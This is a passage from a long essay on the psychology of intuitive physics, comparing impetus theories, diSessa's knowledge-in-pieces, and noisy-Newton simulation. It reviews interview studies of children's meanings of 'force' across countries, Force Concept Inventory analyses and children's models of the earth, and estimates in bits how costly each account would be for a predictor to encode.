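As the coin rises, a person who saw only the hand push it applies "force as mover" and infers an upward force. The coin slows down, which fits "dying away", and the person says that the force is wearing off. At the top, the coin seems to hang still for an instant. If the person now thinks of gravity pulling down, the two opposed influences and the standstill trigger "dynamic balance", and the person concludes that the hand's force must equal gravity there. When the coin reverses direction, "overcoming" applies, and the person concludes that gravity is now stronger than the hand's force. An interviewer who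 heard all this would write down something very close to McCloskey's two principles.

The accounts predict different answers when the same person is asked about other situations. Someone who believes that every moving object contains a fading force should mention one when explaining a puck that slides across ice. On the pieces view, the person may say only that the puck slows down because moving things do, since the question contains no conflict that calls for a second force. The person may also explain the toss differently when the question changes, as the student J did.

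diSessa found early evidence of force as mover in *Unlearning Aristotelian Physics*, a study of elementary-school pupils who steered a simulated object, the dynaturtle, around a computer screen. The object obeyed Newton's laws, so a sideways kick to a moving dynaturtle sent it off at a slant. The pupils strongly expected it to go in the direction of the kick. diSessa wrote then that their behaviour showed discrete and definite "theories" where he might have expected a gradual gain in skill. This sounds like the rival view. But all the pupils' attempts involved kicking the same object, and a single element that is triggered by every kick would look like a theory for as long as the task lasted.

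Redish, in *A Theoretical Framework for Physics Education Research*, offers a possible mechanism for triggers. An active neuron can activate or inhibit the neurons it connects to, so one idea may bring up some ideas and suppress others. Redish says that neurons mainly provide metaphors for thought at this level. A theory would also have to exist in a network of neurons, so the mechanism does not favour the pieces view.

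The weakness of diSessa's explanation is that it came after the answers. With hundreds of elements to choose from, a researcher could probably find four that fit the opposite answer. The explanation becomes a prediction only if the researcher states beforehand what triggers each element, and those triggers must then hold for new questions.

### How consistently people apply impetus

Cooke and Breedin ran the most detailed of the early tests of consistency. They gave 60 people four problems: the tube, a ball that rolls off a cliff, the pendulum, and a rocket that drifts sideways through space and then fires its engine at right angles to its path. Each problem came in three versions with slightly different drawings. For example, the tube began with a straight piece in one version, and its exit pointed down the page in another. Half the participants drew the path, the other half chose one of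 four paths, and all wrote an explanation.

The rocket and the ball rolling off the cliff both follow a parabola, because each moves at a steady speed in one direction and accelerates in another. But participants were right about the cliff 72% of the time and about the rocket 31% of the time. People without a college physics course also did better when choosing a path (61%) than when drawing one (41%). A person who deduces the path from a theory, true or false, should give the same answer whether choosing or drawing.

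People made many fewer errors on the tube problem than in McCloskey's experiment. Overall, 8% of the answers were wrong, rising to 13% among people who had not taken a physics course and who drew the path. Two judges matched each drawing to the most similar of the four printed options, so they may have counted some slightly curved lines as straight.

Cooke and Breedin counted people as having a naive theory if they made the same kind of error in explaining all three versions of at least two problems. They classified an explanation as impetus if it mentioned an internal force, its fading, or one force overcoming another. Three of the 60 participants met the standard, all with impetus explanations, but they also made other kinds of error. In a second experiment, with 148 people and without the pendulum, nobody met it with impetus explanations and one person met it with "surface" explanations,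 such as that a ball will follow the cliff because the cliff is curved.

The standard was strict, but 11 participants in the first experiment and 30 in the second met it by giving consistent Newtonian explanations. It is therefore hard to blame the result entirely on inattention or the method. The comparison is still not quite fair, because a physics course teaches people to explain things in set phrases.

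Cooke and Breedin concluded that people construct their explanations on the fly. People draw on the picture, the wording, the available options and whatever knowledge comes to mind, including familiar cases, half-remembered physics terms and occasionally an impetus theory. Cooke and Breedin also describe earlier work by Mary Kaiser and her colleagues that fits this well, in which people made fewer errors on the tube problem when the tube was a coiled garden hose with water running through it.

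Ranney agreed that context strongly influences answers, and his own research supports that view, but he thought these experiments showed much less than Cooke and Breedin claimed. He objected that they treated different kinds of error as products of one theory. If a curved path and a straight fall come from different beliefs, someone who holds both beliefs firmly will look inconsistent to a researcher who expects a single impetus theory. He also pointed out that the "correct" path for two of the three cliff problems ended in a vertical drop, which cannot happen without air resistance and is itself a common misconception. Finally, he argued that even people who had a theory would not look highly consistent, because their memories are limited and the contexts they face change.

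Ranney also objected to the written explanations. Almost half of the answers in the first experiment were too vague to reveal any belief, because people left out a force or just described the path again. When Cooke and Breedin asked for more detail in the second experiment, 44% were still vague. An interviewer could have asked what people meant by an answer like "It has momentum", which may be correct physics or impetus theory, depending on the speaker. After the second experiment, a questionnaire included seven true-or-false statements about impetus, and all but three of the 148 people answered at least one of them as an impetus theorist would. Ranney took this as a sign that the written explanations had missed many impetus ideas. But the questionnaire is weak evidence, because people without much physics gave an average of 4.4 impetus answers out of seven, and random guessing would give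 3.5. Ranney himself thought some of the statements were badly worded.

In their reply to him, Cooke and Breedin addressed, among other points, his belief that constructing explanations on the fly rules out consistency over time. In principle the two are compatible, since a person who improvises from the same picture and the same memories may well give the same answer a month later. As long as the picture does not change, a predictor can encode this person as easily as one with a stored theory.

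They also disagreed about whether impetus explanations are related to wrong paths. Cooke and Breedin said they were not, since fewer than half of the impetus explanations came with a wrong path. Ranney answered that one must compare this rate with the rate of wrong paths among answers that did not mention impetus. In the second experiment, 44% of impetus explanations came with a wrong path, against about 22% of all other answers. So the two are related, but knowing whether someone gave an impetus explanation saves only about 0.015 bits per answer in encoding whether the path is right. Knowing which of the three problems the person was solving saves about 0.05 bits.

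In Ranney's own study, with the pendulum bob and the trapeze artist, the 20% rate of matching predictions may be no better than chance. If people's answers were spread evenly over five kinds of path, unrelated answers would match just as often. Even among people who thought the situations fundamentally similar, predictions did not match much more often. These people apparently saw that one principle should cover both cases but had no principle they could use to decide what to draw.

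The consistent explanations that Anderson and colleagues found are the hardest result to reconcile with Cooke and Breedin's. The methods differed, so the conflict may come from the tasks or from how the researchers classified the explanations. Cooke and Breedin found that people were better at predicting the ball's path than at explaining it. In their second experiment, 43% of all answers combined a correct path with an incorrect or incomplete explanation, while only two answers out of 1,332 combined a wrong path with a correct explanation.

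### Newton's laws with noisy perception

The third account starts from this kind of competence. Sanborn, Mansinghka and Griffiths (2013), in *Reconciling intuitive physics and Newtonian mechanics for colliding objects*, examined how people judge the masses of two objects that they have just watched collide. If the objects move along a line, conservation of momentum fixes the ratio of the masses:

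m1 / m2 = (v2 − u2) / (u1 − v1),

where u1 and u2 are the velocities before the collision and v1 and v2 are those after it. Suppose the first object arrives at a speed of 10 and hits a second object at rest. Afterwards they move on at speeds of 2 and 8. The ratio is 8/8 = 1, so the masses are equal. A viewer who sees the second object leave at 6 will get 6/8 = 0.75, and will think that it is a third heavier than the first. The viewer has used the correct law on a wrong measurement.

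Random mistakes of this sort would mostly cancel out across many viewers. But the model also assumes that people combine what they see with what they expect, using the same Bayesian rule that Gopnik and Wellman apply to children's theories. When the evidence is unclear, expectations about likely speeds and masses count for more and pull everyone's judgements in the same direction. Sanborn and his colleagues showed that the model reproduces several errors that psychologists had taken as evidence for rules of thumb. A single set of parameters also fitted judgements about whether one object had caused another to move.

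Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, extended the idea to more complicated scenes, such as towers of blocks. They proposed that people have something like the physics program in a video game. In their account, it runs a scene forward several times, each time from slightly different guesses about where the blocks are. The person's judgement of how likely the tower is to fall is the share of runs in which it falls. One model of this kind fitted people's answers in five tasks.

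An invented example shows how noisy perception can lead most people to the same wrong answer. Ten blocks stand in a stack that looks precarious but is stable. At each of its nine joints, a viewer has a 10% chance of misjudging the positions so badly that the upper block seems to be slipping off. If these mistakes are independent, the chance that a viewer sees all nine joints as safe is 0.9^9, or about 39%. The other 61% of viewers will say that the stack is about to fall, even though none of them is applying a false principle of physics.

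Noise does not explain the classic errors nearly as well. Someone who misjudges the direction in which a ball leaves a tube should draw a straight line at a slightly wrong angle, to one side about as often as to the other. Noise would not lead them to draw a path that keeps curving in the direction of the tube, or to say that an upward force acts on a tossed coin. A defender of the third account may reply that diagrams and questions about force test what people can say, while the simulator works on what they see. Cooke and Breedin report that Shanon found more Newtonian answers when people saw the problems than when they read them. Kaiser and her colleagues found that people did better on unfamiliar problems when the display moved. Cooke and Breedin's own moving displays made no difference to the paths people chose or drew, perhaps because the animation was unrealistic. But seeing the event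 does not guarantee a correct judgement, and Hecht and Bertamini (2000) describe people's perceptual knowledge of such events as "far from perfect" too.

A more direct challenge came from Ludwin-Peery, Bramley, Davis and Gureckis (2020) in *Broken Physics*. They showed people videos of physical scenes and asked how likely it was that a certain event would happen next, or that two events would both happen. People tended to rate the pair as more likely than one of its members. This is the conjunction fallacy, which psychologists already knew from verbal puzzles, and it breaks the rule

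P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

A simulator that estimates probabilities by counting outcomes in one set of runs has to follow the rule. If the ball both hits the block and knocks it over in 40 of 100 runs, then it hits the block in at least 40. More noise in the starting positions can change both counts, but the first still can't exceed the second. Using separate runs for each question could occasionally break the rule by chance, but not regularly in the same direction. The result held in three experiments, including one with new scenes.

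Bass, Smith, Bonawitz and Ullman (2021) defended simulation in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*. They suggest that people save effort by simulating only the parts of a scene that seem relevant. A question about two events may bring in an object that a question about one event leaves out. The two answers then come from different simulations, and the outcomes in which both events happen need not be a subset of those in which the one event happens. Their model fitted people's ratings well, but it makes the third account less simple. If the wording of a question decides what people simulate, a predictor has to learn how wording selects objects, much as it would have to learn what triggers a p-prim.

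### One ability or several

All three accounts may be right about different tasks. In *How many factors underly cognitive mechanics?* (2025), Hartshorne, Gutierrez and Li noted that the fields that study everyday mechanics have reached incompatible conclusions. In education research, people often score near chance, even after a college course, while in cognitive psychology they often score near the maximum. Developmental psychologists describe mistakes that babies make and children outgrow, which would make adults more accurate than education researchers find them to be. Because all these fields have replicated findings, the authors suspect that people use several mental mechanisms for mechanics and that different tasks draw on different ones.

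They tested part of this idea by combining five multiple-choice physics tests, including the Force Concept Inventory, into one set of 121 questions. After excluding inattentive participants, they had answers from 463 people. Accuracy was 29%, although the same people got 81% of some easier questions right. They then looked for groups of questions on which the same people tended to succeed. The analysis suggested four factors, whereas a single score for each person should account for most of the pattern if everyday mechanics were one ability.

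Two of the classic problem types differed in how they related to the factors. The 12 questions about tossed objects had average loadings of 0.28 on the first factor and 0.37 on the third. A loading near zero means a factor has almost nothing to do with success on a question. The seven questions about a ball leaving circular motion, which are versions of the tube problem, had average loadings of 0.02 and −0.01 on those factors and at most 0.13 on the others. So a person's success with tossed balls may do little to predict their success with tubes, even though one impetus theory is supposed to explain the errors in both.

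This is some evidence against a single theory, but it has other possible explanations. The first and third factors were the ones most closely related to a particular test in the set, especially its questions without graphs, so they may partly reflect the style of that test. The analysis also counted answers only as right or wrong, so two people who got everything wrong would look identical even if one gave the impetus answer each time and the other guessed. Hartshorne and colleagues add that their method cannot easily distinguish several separate mechanisms from several components of one mechanism, and they found no obvious interpretation for the four factors.

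### What each account would cost to encode

McCloskey's two principles are short, about the length of the wrong rule that took 200 bits in the earlier example. With two more clauses, that impetus can be curved and that carrying an object gives it none, the theory might take 300 bits, if each clause takes 50. The selector takes far more bits. In Cooke and Breedin's second experiment, only 11 of 148 people gave impetus explanations for all three versions of at least one problem, so a predictor that stored the impetus theory would have to learn, almost answer by answer, when people were using it.

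A stock of elements takes more bits to store, but it may be possible to predict from the question which ones people will use. Cooke and Breedin's first experiment gives a rough measure of how much the question helps. Participants without a college course who drew the paths got about 87% of the tube problems right, 40% of the cliffs, 24% of the pendulums and 11% of the rockets. A predictor using only their average, 41%, would need 0.97 bits per answer to encode whether it was right. With a separate rate for each problem, it would need 0.71. Over the 180 answers in this group, that saves 47 bits, more than it takes to store the three extra rates. A theory with the right clauses could also produce these differences, so the saving is not evidence for p-prims. It does show that some of the apparent inconsistency depends on the question and can be predicted from it.

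Elements may also be useful outside mechanics. In diSessa's 2017 study, a high-school class worked out for itself, in an hour or two, a correct account of how objects at different temperatures reach the same temperature. He concluded that the students built it from intuitive elements he had previously described in mechanics. If the same element serves for pushes and for heat, a predictor can store its content once and add only a new trigger, which would take 20 bits instead of 50 at the lengths assumed earlier. The evidence comes from a single class, and diSessa was identifying elements from his own catalogue.

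On the third account, the errors add very little to the model. A predictor that already contains the laws of collision needs only a few numbers to describe the noise and people's expectations. Three numbers, each precise to one part in a thousand, take about 30 bits. The same numbers work for every combination of speeds, whereas a predictor without the laws would have to store people's typical judgement for each combination separately. The saving is largest in the model, because the noise remains unpredictable. In the example of the ten blocks, even a predictor with an exact model of people's perception needs 0.96 bits to encode each person's answer, close to the 1 bit needed for a coin toss. Towers also require more than a law or two. A program that simulates contact and friction might take many thousands of bits, and would save more than that only if the data contained a great many judgements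 about such scenes.

On the third account, people's errors are Newtonian inferences from noisy measurements, so there is no separate false theory for a predictor to store. The predictor would need Newton's laws even for data in which every answer was wrong. On the other two accounts, a predictor stores the true theory for the correct answers and something else for the errors, and it could in principle save bits by leaving out the true theory if few people ever stated it.

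This advantage may be very small in written text. In the experiments that support the third account, people judged collisions, towers and other visible scenes. Text contains relatively few such judgements and many explanations, and Cooke and Breedin's participants were much worse at explaining paths than at predicting them. A model of noisy perception doesn't help a predictor encode the sentence "the force of the throw wears off", which requires either the impetus theory or the elements that imitate it.

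## The meaning of force: interviews with children and answers to a physics test

Most of the experiments on tubes, cliffs and tossed coins tested adults, many of whom had taken a physics course. In *The Changing Meanings of Force* (2002), Ioannides and Vosniadou interviewed children, and their results are the best evidence in mechanics for consistent naive theories. Researchers have since repeated the interviews in five other countries and found far less consistency.

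### Seven meanings of force

The 105 children came from one Greek school. Fifteen were in kindergarten, with an average age of five and a half, and thirty each were in the fourth, sixth and ninth grades. An interviewer showed them simple drawings of stones and balloons that were standing on the ground or a hill, falling, flying through the air after being thrown, or being pushed by someone. The 27 questions asked whether there was a force on the object and why, and some asked the child to compare two objects.

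Ioannides and Vosniadou expected four core meanings of the word "force":

- *Internal force*: things have force because they are big or heavy.
- *Acquired force*: a moving thing has gained a force, which disappears when it stops.
- *Push or pull*: there is a force on a thing when someone pushes or pulls it, whether or not it moves.
- *Gravity*: the earth attracts things.

For each meaning, the researchers worked out how a child who used it consistently would answer, then compared the children's answers with these patterns. Many children used the internal and acquired meanings, but none mentioned only gravity and only one used just push or pull, so the researchers added composite meanings. For example, a child with the "internal and acquired" meaning explains force by weight when a stone is at rest and by motion when someone has thrown it. With these additions, 93 of the 105 children fitted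 one of seven meanings, according to counts reported by diSessa and colleagues.

| Meaning of force | Kindergarten | 4th grade | 6th grade | 9th grade | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Internal, but less in moving things | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Internal and acquired | 4 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 24 |
| Acquired | 0 | 5 | 11 | 2 | 18 |
| Acquired, and push or pull | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
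| Push or pull | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gravity and other | 0 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 20 |
| Mixed (no consistent meaning) | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 12 |

The table also gives the cost of the selector. If a predictor knows these proportions, the average number of bits it needs to specify a child's category is

−Σ p_i log2 p_i = 2.7 bits,

where p_i is the share of children in category i. Eight equally common categories would take 3 bits. If the predictor also knows the child's grade, the average falls to 2.0 bits, because kindergartners mostly think of weight and ninth graders mostly mention gravity or pushes. Stating the meanings themselves takes a few sentences, once for the whole population. If the result is right, then, two or three bits per child are enough to predict most of an interview.

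Knowing a child's meaning of force is not quite enough to predict all of the child's answers, because the meanings leave some answers open. A child with the internal meaning may say that a small stone has less force than a big one or that it has none. If every question left two equally likely answers open, each answer would take one more bit to specify. "Gravity and other" is the loosest category. Ioannides and Vosniadou listed five versions of it, and about half of the children in the category held the most common one. If the rest were spread evenly over the other four, specifying the version would take 2 more bits on average.

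The researchers also revised their list of meanings after seeing the answers, then measured how well the revised list fitted those same answers, so a second sample was an important test.

### The American replication

Vosniadou encouraged diSessa to conduct a similar study in the United States. He and his colleagues interviewed 30 people, of whom nine were in preschool, nine in elementary school, six in middle school and six in high school. None of the high-school students had taken a physics class.

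The team kept the drawings of stones but dropped the balloons and the hills of different heights. They arranged the remaining questions in ten sets. In each set, they asked about the force in two drawings and then whether the two forces were the same. In half of the sets, they asked about a "push or pull" instead of a "force". The researchers coded whether the child saw a force, where it came from and which of the two was greater. Unlike Ioannides and Vosniadou, they did not code the children's reasons, which they found too vague. This should have made it easier for a child to count as consistent, because fewer details had to match.

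Only five of the 30 children matched one of the seven meanings on all ten sets, and all five matched "gravity and other". The preschoolers seemed to be playing a game with the interviewer and often gave fanciful answers, such as that "little lobsters" caused the forces. diSessa and his colleagues therefore gave more weight to the 21 older children. Even when they allowed two misses in ten, only 10 of the 21 matched any meaning, and nine of those matched "gravity and other".

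The team had expected to reproduce the Greek result and looked for mistakes in their own work. The most likely causes seemed to be two changes to the questions, the added comparisons and the different wording. Leaving out the added comparisons did not bring any more children within two misses. The wording also made little difference. Two of the 21 older children changed their answer when the interviewers asked about a large stone on the ground once as a "force" and once as a "push or pull". Four of the 21 changed their answer when they heard the question again in identical words later in the interview.

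That last figure, about 19%, matters for the whole dispute because it means that even when a child's first answer is known, encoding the answer to the same question a few minutes later still takes 0.70 bits. No list of meanings can eliminate those bits unless it also explains why children change their minds. diSessa and his colleagues could not tell whether the changes were mistakes or the effect of something in the interview.

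It also suggests that a child could hold a theory and still fail the test. Suppose a child has one firm meaning but accidentally gives the wrong yes-or-no answer with probability e. Two answers to the same question then disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), which equals 19% when e is about 10.7%. Each set has two such questions, so accidental errors would spoil about one set in five. By this estimate, only 10% of children with one firm meaning would match on all ten sets, and 67% would match with two misses allowed. The actual figure among the older children was 48%. Four children are too few to estimate an error rate reliably, but part of what looks like fragmentation may be accidental error. Both take bits to encode when predicting children's answers.

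diSessa and colleagues also considered whether the children had consistent meanings that nobody had thought of. They used each child's answers as a pattern and counted how many other children matched it within two misses. If 90% of the children had shared seven meanings, there should have been at least 39 matching pairs. There were 11, about what one would expect from 15 to 20 different patterns. Random answers would have produced 0.02 pairs on average. So the children's answers had a good deal in common, but a library with a pattern for every two children would save a predictor very little.

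### What a near match costs

Even when a child fits a meaning on eight sets out of ten, specifying the two exceptions takes twice as many bits as specifying the meaning. There are 45 ways to choose two sets out of ten, so specifying them takes log2 45 = 5.5 bits. Specifying five exceptions takes 8.0 bits, because there are 252 ways to choose them.

The predictor must also encode the deviant answers. Leaving aside where the force comes from, a set has six possible answers. The child may see no force in either drawing, a force in only the first, a force in only the second, or a force in both, which may then be greater in the first, greater in the second or equal. If the meaning predicts one of these six and the child gives another, specifying which takes up to log2 5 = 2.3 bits. Finally, the receiver has to know how many sets deviate, which takes 3.5 bits if all numbers from zero to ten are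 equally likely. With the Greek proportions for the meanings, the totals are:

| Sets that deviate | Meaning | Number of deviations | Which sets | Deviant answers | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 16.3 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 8.0 | 11.6 | 25.8 |

Encoding the ten answers without any theory, as ten choices among six equally likely options, also takes 25.8 bits. A meaning that fits only half of a child's answers therefore saves no bits. In practice, a meaning would stop being useful with fewer than five misses, because an encoding without a theory could still use shorter codes for common answers. Two misses remove about half of the saving from a perfect match.

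### Bells, blocks and yo-yos

After the ten sets, the same people answered questions about real objects. diSessa chose questions that he expected to trigger different p-prims, although none of the seven meanings gave a reason to answer them differently.

One pair of questions compared a ball whirling on a string with a ball running round inside a circular tube. Both balls need a force towards the centre, but the string seems to pull the ball, while the tube seems only to be in its way. Twelve of the 18 older children who answered said the forces were different. In the "gravity and other" group, three of the eight said the forces were equal, three said the string's was greater, and two said the forces differed but neither was greater. Even when a child is known to be in this group, encoding this one answer would still take about 1.6 bits.

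In another pair, a big block leaned on a small one and then a small block leaned on a big one. The blocks push equally hard on each other in both cases. diSessa and his colleagues predicted that children would give the leaning block the greater force, because it would seem active and the other block would seem only to support it. Seven of the eight "gravity and other" children changed their answer according to which block leaned, and four of the eight followed the predicted pattern. But the eight children gave seven different combinations of answers. Specifying a child's combination takes 2.75 bits on average, almost as much as the 3 bits needed to identify the child.

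Some children's answers about a struck bell described a kind of force that the seven meanings did not include. About half of the children from elementary school upward said there was a force in or around the ringing bell, and most of them called it vibration. This force wasn't the bell's weight, nobody was pushing the bell, and the bell stayed in place. Many thought the force travelled outward by itself, and one middle-school pupil described it as "more of a force radiating from the bell".

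Two further tasks were about what forces do. Everyone agreed that a block moves in the direction of a single push. When two equal pushes acted at right angles, the high-school students all said that the block would move diagonally. Some younger children said that the pushes would cancel or that the block would alternate between directions, and when one push was stronger, several said that the bigger one wins. In the last task, the interviewer asked what would happen if someone gently pulled the string of a yo-yo standing on its edge. Five of eight preschoolers correctly said that it would roll in the direction of the pull, but all six high-school students expected the pull to spin the yo-yo and roll it the other way. According to diSessa, older children have learned more about spinning things and apply this knowledge where it gives the wrong answer.

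These results partly counter the complaint that p-prims explain answers only after researchers have seen them, since diSessa had described the expected reactions in 1993. But only seven of the 19 older children who answered gave the predicted pattern for the leaning blocks. The questions are also a poor test of the tighter meanings, because almost everyone who matched any meaning was in the loosest category. A defender of the Greek study could add that its seven meanings covered only when a force exists and how big it is. diSessa and his colleagues reply that a student also has to learn all the other aspects of force.

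### Coding, language and schooling

The two teams' results may have differed because they coded their interviews differently, or because their children spoke different languages and attended different schools. To separate these explanations, Ozdemir and Clark (2009), in *Knowledge Structure Coherence in Turkish Students' Understanding of Force*, interviewed Turkish students and coded every interview by both methods. By either method, the students were somewhat more consistent than the Americans but closer to them than to the Greeks. On closer reading, some students whose answers fitted a category did not have a coherent understanding of the meaning it stood for, so fitting a category is weaker evidence of a theory than the Greek percentages suggest.

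In 2011, Clark, D'Angelo and Schleigh extended the comparison to 201 students in the United States, Mexico, China, the Philippines and a second Turkish city, again using both coding methods. They concluded that differences in coding were unlikely to explain the conflict. Students' consistency and the meanings they gave to force varied between countries, perhaps because of language, culture or schooling, but too little to account for the difference between the original studies. Overall, the results were closer to those of the original American study.

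Clark, Menekse and colleagues (2013), in *Exploring Sources of Variation in Studies of Knowledge Structure Coherence*, recoded the interviews of the 78 students in the two Turkish samples, which came from different cities. Turkey has a national curriculum and state-approved textbooks, so students in different cities learn much the same physics. With both coding methods, about 10% of the students matched one meaning on all ten sets, and about 55% matched one on at least eight. Students in the two cities did not differ significantly in how consistent they were or in which meanings they used, whereas earlier studies had found differences between American schools. Clark and his colleagues took this contrast as a sign that school systems cause much of the variation.

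The coding method could still matter for small groups. In one city, the researchers compared high-school students who had chosen different subjects. Of the seven social-science students, one matched a meaning on at least eight sets by diSessa's method, but four did by Ioannides and Vosniadou's. Of the eight science and mathematics students, seven did by either method. So the coding method can change how individual students are classified, but across all 78 its effect is far too small to turn 10% into 90%.

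Together, the studies count against the coding method, the added comparisons and the words "push or pull" as the main cause of the conflict. They also make it unlikely that English-speaking children are unusually inconsistent. But none of the studies included Greek children, so the conflict could still come from a difference between Greek children and the others, or from the way Ioannides and Vosniadou ran their interviews. diSessa and colleagues wondered whether their own slower pace had given children more time to reconsider, but doubted that this could explain such a large difference.

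The other is the Greek word for force, *dynamis*, which also means strength or power, so Greek children may have had a clearer everyday idea of what the question meant. A child who takes "Is there a force on this stone?" to mean "Is this stone strong?" can consistently say that big stones have more force without having a theory of why things move. Clark and colleagues see a similar weakness in the whole series of studies, because the questions test what children mean by "force" as well as what they think happens to stones. They suggest asking where a thrown stone will go and why, without using the word "force".

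### Whether teaching causes the fragmentation

Vosniadou holds that children's ideas are consistent until teaching produces hybrids. This would explain inconsistent answers without giving up the claim that children start with coherent theories. A student who hears about gravity in class, for instance, adds it to the acquired force she already believes in. Ioannides and Vosniadou point out that such hybrids became more common among the older Greek children, and conclude that instruction increases fragmentation.

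If they are right, younger children should be more consistent than older ones. Their own table does not clearly show this. The share of children with a mixed meaning was 13% in kindergarten, 20% in fourth grade, 13% in sixth grade and zero in ninth grade, where pupils had had the most teaching. In the American study, the answers of the preschoolers were the most scattered. In the two Turkish cities, the share who matched a meaning on at least eight sets, by Ioannides and Vosniadou's coding, was:

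- 27% before school;
- 47% in elementary school;
- 67% in middle school;
- 74% in high school.

Two facts weaken this refutation. More of the older students fell into "gravity and other", which can hide much inconsistency, and diSessa's coding did not show a significant rise with age. Very young children may also lose interest or misunderstand a question, which would make them look less coherent than they are. The Americans had not taken physics, but all the high-school students said that gravity acted on every object, so they had learned something about it somewhere. Still, the evidence makes it hard to claim that inconsistency begins with physics lessons.

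Vosniadou has since changed her position. Clark and colleagues quote a later paper by Vosniadou and Skopeliti that describes a framework theory as "a very skeletal structure that imposes only some general constraints" on explanations, with room to adjust to the situation. This fits the replications much better, but it loses much of the saving in bits. The general constraints rule out some answers, but predicting which of the remaining answers a child will give still requires information about the situation.

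### A physics test with misconceptions as wrong answers

The interview studies have few participants, but very large numbers of physics students have taken the Force Concept Inventory. The test has 30 multiple-choice questions with five options each. Its wrong options are common misconceptions, so a wrong answer gives some evidence of what the student believes. Encoding a student's answers without any knowledge of students would take log2 5 ≈ 2.3 bits per answer, or about 70 bits for the whole test.

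Researchers have argued since 1995 over whether the answers form a coherent whole. Huffman and Heller used factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that the same students tend to get right. They found that the questions were only loosely related and argued that the test might measure separate bits of knowledge rather than one concept of force. Halloun and Hestenes, who had helped develop the test, defended it by arguing that the coherence assumed in the test is that of Newton's physics, and that students who have not yet learned that physics should not be expected to show it in their answers.

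Both sides could therefore accept that beginners' correct answers are loosely connected. This doesn't settle whether their wrong answers are also loosely connected, because scoring answers only as right or wrong treats every wrong option alike.

Later researchers analysed which wrong options students chose. Scott and Schumayer used factor analysis and found clusters that corresponded to known misconceptions. They interpreted these clusters as coherent non-Newtonian views of the world. Modified module analysis finds similar groups using a network in which each wrong option is a point. It connects two options if students who choose one are especially likely to choose the other, then identifies densely connected groups. An analysis published in 2025 reported 15 coherent misconceptions.

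These results are good evidence for coherence if "coherent" means that certain wrong answers go together in a population. The theory view needs further evidence, because it claims that individual students apply a principle consistently.

### Clusters without consistent students

An invented example shows how much the two claims can differ. Twelve questions each have one option that fits the impetus theory, and students choose it in 40% of all answers. In population A, no student answers consistently. On each question, half of the students choose the impetus option with a probability of 60%, independently of their other answers, and the other half do so with a probability of 20%. The first half may have had more experiences that trigger the relevant elements.

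In population B, one student in six is perfectly consistent. Of these, 40% choose the impetus option every time and 60% never do. Each of the other students has a 40% chance of choosing it on each question, independent of their other answers.

The correlation between two of the questions is the covariance of the answers divided by their variance. The variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 in both populations. In population A, the covariance comes from the difference between the two halves, whose probabilities lie 0.2 above and below the average, so it is 0.2² = 0.04. In population B, only the consistent sixth contributes, so the covariance is 0.24 / 6 = 0.04. The correlation in both populations is therefore 0.04 / 0.24 ≈ 0.17.

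| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Students with a consistent view | none | 1 in 6 |
| Answers that fit the impetus theory | 40% | 40% |
| Correlation between any two questions | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Students who choose the impetus option all twelve times | 0.1% | 6.7% |
| Bits saved per student by using the cluster | 0.7 | 1.1 |

With several thousand students, a correlation of 0.17 is easy to distinguish from chance. These methods work from correlations between pairs of options, so they would find the same cluster in both populations and could not show whether anyone in either held a theory. To find out, researchers have to count how often the same student chooses the options in a cluster, as Ioannides and Vosniadou did with their interviews. Questions may also cluster only because they share a picture or similar wording.

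The last row of the table compares two ways of predicting which of a student's twelve answers fit the impetus theory. The first uses only the overall rate of 40% and needs 11.7 bits to encode the pattern for one student. The second also uses the mix of student types in the population, and infers the student's type from the answers already encoded. In population A, this saves 0.7 bits, about 6%.

Knowing which wrong option is popular can save much more. If one option accounts for 70% of the wrong answers to a question and the other three for 10% each, specifying a wrong answer takes 1.36 bits instead of 2. That saves 0.64 bits on each wrong answer, about ten times the saving per answer from the cluster in population A. Many people must make the same mistake on the same question for this to work, but none of them has to be consistent.

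Students can also be inconsistent between two versions of one problem. In one comparison, students compared the two forces on an object moving at constant speed. On an open-ended exam problem, 90% correctly said the forces were equal, but only 54% did so on the corresponding multiple-choice question. At least 36% must therefore have answered the first correctly and the second incorrectly. The wrong option may have reminded them of an idea they would not have thought of by themselves.

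A list of 15 misconceptions thus helps predict a student's answer only if the predictor can tell which one the student will use. If all 15 are equally likely, specifying one takes 3.9 bits, while specifying one of the four wrong options directly takes 2. The list saves bits when the question or the student's earlier answers narrow the choice to one or two misconceptions. The interviews suggest that the question often helps, and that earlier answers help much less than the Greek study implied.

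## The shape of the earth

The earth looks flat and motionless from the ground, and children cannot find out that it is a spinning ball by pushing or throwing things. Nobes, Frède and Panagiotaki (2022), in *Astronomers’ representations of the earth and day / night cycle*, regard this as a rare chance to separate what children work out for themselves from what others tell them. They argue that hardly anyone tells children that the earth is flat, so a child with a flat-earth theory must have built it from observation. This argument is weaker in Burkina Faso, where storytellers and elders tell children that the earth is flat, while schoolteachers tell them that it is not.

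### Six models of the earth

Vosniadou and Brewer (1992), in *Mental models of the earth*, interviewed American children in the first, third and fifth grades. According to PsyBlog's *How Children Learn the Earth Isn’t Flat*, sixty children aged 6 to 11 each answered 48 questions. They drew the earth, the sky and the place where people live, and said what shape the earth is, whether it has an end or edge, and where someone would end up after walking in a straight line for many days. A child can answer the question about shape by repeating a fact, but the question about walking is harder because few children have heard the answer. Vosniadou calls questions like the one about walking generative and relies on them most.

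Many children said that the earth is round but has an edge from which people could fall. Vosniadou and Brewer argued that much of this apparent inconsistency disappears if each child is consistently describing an earth of some other shape. They identified five alternatives to the scientific sphere:

- *Rectangular earth*: a flat, rectangular object with ground beneath it.
- *Disc earth*: the same, but shaped like a disc.
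- *Dual earth*: two earths, a round one up in the sky and a flat one where people live.
- *Hollow sphere*: a ball with people living on flat ground inside it.
- *Flattened sphere*: a ball with a flat top and bottom, where people live.

On their account, children first think of the earth as a rectangle or a disc, before they hear that it is a ball. The other three models are synthetic, meaning that children create them by combining what they hear with their existing assumptions that the ground is flat and that unsupported things fall. In *Mental Models of the Day Night Cycle* (1994), the same researchers call such assumptions presuppositions and say they may be innate or learned.

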